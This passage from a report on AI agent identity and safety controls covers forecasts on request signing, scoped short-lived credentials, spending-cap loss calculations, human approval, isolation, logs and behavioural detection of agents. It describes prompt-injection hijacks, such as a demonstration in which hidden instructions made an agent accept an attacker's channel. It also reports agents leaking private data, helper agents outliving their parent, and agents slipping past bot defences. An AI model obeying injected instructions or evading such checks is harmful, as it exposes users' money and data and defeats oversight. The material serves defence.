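| A large intermediary reports valid signatures on 40% of agent requests | Open-web signing, chance of 50% by 2035 | 75% | 90% |
| Google tells websites to rely on its agents' signatures instead of addresses | Open-web signing, chance of 50% by 2035 | 75% | 85% |
| A card network takes over fraud losses on signed agents' orders | Open-web verifying, range for 2030 | 40–85% | 50–90% |
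| A popular framework turns out to create guessable keys | Open-web verifying, chance of 50% by 2035 | 85% | 70% |
| Cloudflare starts refusing unsigned agents by default | Open-web enforcing, chance of 50% by 2035 | 25% | 50% |
| Web Bot Auth hasn't reached the IETF's steering group by the end of 2027 | Chance of an open-web mandate by the end of 2028 | 30% | 20% |
| MCP's official software proves the client's identity with a key by default | Tool signing, chance of 50% by 2035 | 60% | 80% |
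| Most new public MCP servers require that proof | Tool verifying and enforcing, chances of 50% by 2035 | 45% and 35% | 65% and 55% |
| US federal contracts require separate identities for agents | Company signing and enforcing, chances of 50% by 2035 | 80% and 50% | 90% and 65% |
| Surveys find that most companies' agents still use employees' logins in 2029 | Company signing and verifying, chances of 50% by 2035 | 80% and 75% | 60% and 55% |

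The IETF's target dates matter less than the companies' defaults. The IETF working group missed its date for the main specifications and then its August 2026 date for a guide to running the system, but operators kept signing. A further delay would mainly hold back governments. Most of the 30% chance of an open-web mandate comes from private companies, which don't need a finished standard to impose one.

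The first of these events is the easiest to bring about. Cloudflare could probably count the signed requests on its own network within days, and a published figure would replace the 25% guess behind the open-web signing estimate.

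## Safety measures that work without agent identity

Even in 2030, many agents will probably still send unsigned requests. A malicious operator can also refuse to sign, or buy a new domain and sign under a name with no record of abuse. Companies therefore need ways to limit the harm an agent can do when they don't know who runs it. They can adopt many of these without waiting for everyone else.

### Who has to act

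In August 2026 the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, completed a framework for safety measures that work without agent identity, commissioned for the Australian government. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) distinguishes three settings: one organisation runs all the interacting agents, agents from several organisations meet in a marketplace with common rules, or agents deal with unknown parties on the open web. In the first setting, the organisation can apply controls to the whole system. On the open web, an organisation can restrict its own agents and treat every other agent as a possible attacker, but preventing wider failures mostly takes public infrastructure that no single company can build.

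The table sorts measures by who must act for them to work.

| Who must act | Measures |
|---|---|
| The agent's operator | Narrow and short-lived credentials, human approval, isolation, logs |
| The service that the agent visits | Limits on each account, delays before large orders, recognising agents by behaviour |
| Two parties, by contract | Spending caps that a payment company enforces, cancellation periods, customer checks, shared logs |
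| Nearly everyone | Agent IDs that any service recognises, revocation that takes effect everywhere, shared reputation records |

### Credentials that expire with the task

A hijacked agent can do whatever its credentials allow, and many credentials allow too much. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that API keys are coarse and that people revoke them manually and irregularly. Even an OAuth token that lets an agent send email doesn't normally specify the recipient or the task. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), many agent frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted, which makes leaks more likely.

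An operator can reduce the risk by giving each run a new credential that covers only what the run needs and expires quickly. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), which draws lessons from security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, recommends such credentials. It also recommends a signed list of permitted targets and actions for each run, in a form that software can enforce, because instructions in ordinary language aren't a reliable barrier.

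Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a kettle for under $60. At first, the agent only has permission to read product pages. Once it has picked a kettle, a separate program issues a credential for one purchase of up to $60 at the shop that sells it. If a malicious web page hijacks the agent before then, the attacker has no credential to make a purchase with.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a program of this kind for cloud systems. The agent never holds a lasting credential. The broker obtains a temporary one for each approved action, with a lifetime of 60 seconds on one type of system and 900 seconds on another. It also checks any limits that the system's own permissions can't express.

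*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests a classifier that uses a task's definition to determine which permissions the task needs. The operator can then set up an agent for that task alone and shut it down afterwards. The classifier's scores come from only 100 synthetic test records, so they are weak evidence about how often it would grant too many permissions in a real company.

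An operator can apply these measures on its own systems, but it can't make an outside service accept credentials that limit what an agent can do. If a shop offers only a customer password, an agent that logs in with it can do everything the customer can do.

### Spending caps and cancellation periods

A spending cap is much more reliable if someone other than the agent enforces it, such as the card issuer. The enforcer also has to check the cap at the right time. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiation, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have prevented this.

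The marketplace could also hold each deal for a day before it becomes final. Sellers would have to agree to this, because a buyer can't simply undo an order once the seller has shipped the goods or hired subcontractors. The delay also slows honest sales, so a shop might use it only for large orders from new customers.

### The greatest loss from a hijacked shopping agent

An operator can work out in advance the most that a hijacked agent could spend:

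greatest loss = spending cap per credential × number of credentials valid before revocation

The number includes every credential that is valid at any point between the hijack and the revocation, even if it expires before the revocation. In a hypothetical example, a company's shopping agent pays from an account that holds $50,000, and a web page hijacks the agent just as it receives a new credential.

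| Arrangement | Cap per credential | Credentials valid before revocation | Greatest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One permanent credential, limited only by the account balance | $50,000 | 1 | $50,000 |
| New credential every 15 minutes, revocation after 24 hours | $200 | 96 | $19,200 |
| New credential every 15 minutes, revocation after 1 hour | $200 | 4 | $800 |
| New credential for each purchase an employee requests, three requests before revocation | $200 | 3 | $600 |

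Credentials that expire after 15 minutes don't limit an attacker's total spending if the agent can renew them without asking anyone. At $200 per credential, the attacker could spend $19,200 in 24 hours. Requiring an employee to request each credential would prevent these automatic renewals. The payment company could also cap spending across all the agent's credentials at $500 in any 24 hours, which would reduce the possible loss over that period to $500.

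An operator that serves many customers also has to multiply the maximum loss per customer by the number of customers whose agents could fail together. Reid and colleagues warn that when many agents run from one specification, a single flaw can cause the same failure in all of them. If a malicious page hijacked the agents of 2,000 customers, each with three credentials capped at $200 each, the total loss could reach $1.2 million, although no customer would lose more than $600.

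The formula covers only money. If a hijacked agent emails a customer list to a stranger, a spending cap doesn't limit the damage and a refund doesn't repair it.

### Human approval

An operator can require a person's consent before an agent does anything consequential. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes that a person sign a limited mandate in advance and then approve individual actions, from another device if necessary. The agent's keys stay in hardware, and trusted software determines which service each key is for, so a hijacked agent can't give its keys to an impostor.

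Human approval works well for a few decisions a day. If an agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes a minute to check, a reviewer needs six hours and 40 minutes, and will probably soon start approving requests without reading them. Reid and colleagues describe two well-studied reasons for this. Reviewers come to trust an automated system and stop forming their own view, and repeated requests wear them out.

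A company could let software handle low-risk, reversible actions and set a maximum load for each human reviewer. When requests exceed that load, the company can add reviewers or pause its less important agents. It can also add known errors to the queue to test whether reviewers are paying attention. If reviewers catch only 6 of 20 such errors, their approval is a weak safeguard.

### Isolation and limits on outbound traffic

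An isolated agent can reach only the files and network addresses its operator has listed. This restricts a hijacked agent, which may try to open a new connection. In a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, hidden instructions made an agent add a chat channel and accept messages through it from an attacker's bot. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents connect only to approved services and treat any address a stranger supplies as information, not as an instruction to connect.

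A list of approved addresses works well for an agent that handles invoices from five suppliers, but much less well for a price-comparison agent, which has to visit shops nobody listed in advance. The operator can instead keep valuable data away from that agent by giving it a placeholder for the customer's card number. Separate software fills in the real number only when the recipient is an approved shop.

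This is safer than telling the agent to keep information private. Reid and colleagues cite a test in which models summarised meetings between several parties and leaked private information about 40% of the time, despite explicit privacy instructions.

Some agents start other agents to help them, and these helpers can keep running after the first agent stops. An operator can prevent this by making the shutdown apply to all of them, giving each one a time limit, and capping how many run at once.

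### Logs, customer checks and legal responsibility

Logs help an operator find out what went wrong. Reid and colleagues recommend recording each agent's actions, its intermediate results and the messages it passes to other agents, and giving every running instance its own internal name. If several agents share an administrator's credential, the log may show only that the administrator's account deleted a file, not which agent did it.

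The company that provides the model can keep its own record of the model's inputs and outputs. If an operator denied that its agent had placed an order, investigators could compare the operator's records with the model provider's. But both sets of records contain a great deal about the agent's users, so each company needs rules on who may read them and when to delete them.

Model providers, hosting companies and payment companies can also check who their customers are, as banks do. These checks link a name to an account, so a shop can benefit without any new software. Chan and colleagues note that a service that already authenticates its users can by default attribute an agent's actions to a user. Some services have only a pseudonym for that user, however. A model provider's checks also don't cover somebody who runs an open-weight model at home, although that person still needs an internet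 connection and a way to pay.

An agent can't pay damages, so the law has to hold a person or company responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its website chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

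Legal responsibility gives a company a reason to adopt the other measures before a regulator orders it to. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which people or roles will answer for an agent system, because investigators may not find a single action that caused a harm. Neither measure deters an operator that victims can't find.

### Recognising unsigned agents by their behaviour

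People and programs use a browser differently, and four studies from 2026 examined whether websites can tell them apart.

*What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled a Chrome browser and compared them with synthetic bot data and recordings of people solving CAPTCHAs. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a test website where seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum.

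*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with people and older kinds of crawler, using details of their network connections and their behaviour on the page. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) used technical details of the connection and browser to analyse 1,383 visits by six agents, several older tools and people to test sites with common bot defences.

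Three of the results below are F1 scores, which combine how many visitors of each type a detector finds with how often its labels are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Study | Main result | Result under harder conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Choudhary and colleagues | Recognised every agent session | Three of four detectors that knew only "human" and "bot" took 30–39% of agent sessions for human |
| Wang and colleagues | F1 of 0.999 | F1 as low as 0.63 on a new type of task, from behaviour alone |
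| Kang and colleagues | Identified every type of visitor correctly | F1 above 0.6 after three requests |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Could tell all six agents from people | Two of the six agents got past every defence |

Choudhary and colleagues closed the gap in their detectors by adding a third category, "agent". The new detectors caught every session, even when the researchers disguised the agent's mouse movements with recordings of real people. But the researchers tested only one agent with one type of automation software, and the detectors recognised traces of that software, not of the model's reasoning. An agent that controls the browser another way might go undetected.

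The other studies have similar limits. All the human visits in the study by Fayolle and colleagues came from two of the researchers' computers. The detector built by Wang and colleagues could only choose among the agents it was trained on. It worked better on new tasks when it also used details of the browser, with a lowest score of 0.93.

Even a small error rate can make an agent detector unreliable on a real site, where agents may be rare. In a test where a third of the sessions were agents, a simple version of the detector from Choudhary and colleagues was right 99.4% of the time when it flagged an agent. With the same error rates on a site where agents make up 1% of sessions, it would be right only about 77% of the time, and the other flagged visitors would be people or ordinary bots. A shop could reasonably give flagged visitors an extra check, but refusing them all would lose it honest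 customers.

Detection also takes time. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy levelled off after about a minute when their detector used both behaviour and browser details. That may be soon enough for a shop that decides at checkout, but it is too late for a publisher that wants to stop an agent from reading one article.

Existing defences did worse than the experimental detectors. When Wang and colleagues switched on Cloudflare's free controls for AI bots, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The seventh was on Cloudflare's list of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it because it identified itself. Fayolle and colleagues found that combining several defences stopped most automated tools, and that stealth modes often made agents easier to detect. They warned that adding many CAPTCHAs could make a site much harder for people to use.

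*Broken Gates* (Ousat, Turkmen et al., 2026) also found that current automation can get past widely used bot defences. It detected them on 35,786 of 350,174 landing pages, about 10%. The true share of sites with bot defences is higher, since many put them on login or checkout pages.

Developers will keep changing their agents, so any detector will need regular retraining. Websites would also have to collect data on how their human visitors type and move the mouse, which would reduce those visitors' privacy.

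### What these measures can't do

A scammer won't cap its own agent's spending or keep honest logs for investigators. A shop has to rely on its own limits and on checks by payment and hosting companies to protect itself from scammers. Behavioural detection may reveal which agent product a visitor is using, but thousands of customers may use the same product.

Tracing harm across organisations is harder still. Suppose a travel company's agent hires a second company's booking agent, which uses a third company's payment agent, and the customer pays twice. Each company may have a complete log of its own part, but they may use different names for the same agent and have no agreement to share records.

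Reid and colleagues propose linking such records through a common identity system and a log that participants can't secretly alter, with each company signing its own entries. A marketplace could require all its members to take part, but nobody has the authority to require this on the open web.

A shop that catches a dishonest operator cannot withdraw trust from it everywhere. The shop can close the operator's account, and the payment company can cancel its cards, but the operator can take its agents to other companies that don't know about the problem. Reid and colleagues also found no organisation able to coordinate an emergency stop across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection a company would have if it interrupted a system that others depend on.

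Spending limits also weaken when one person can open many accounts. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. If a shop risks up to $100 on each new customer, someone with 88 accounts could take $8,800. Signatures alone wouldn't prevent this, because one operator can sign under many domains. The shop would need proof that the accounts belong to different people, which honest customers may not want to give.
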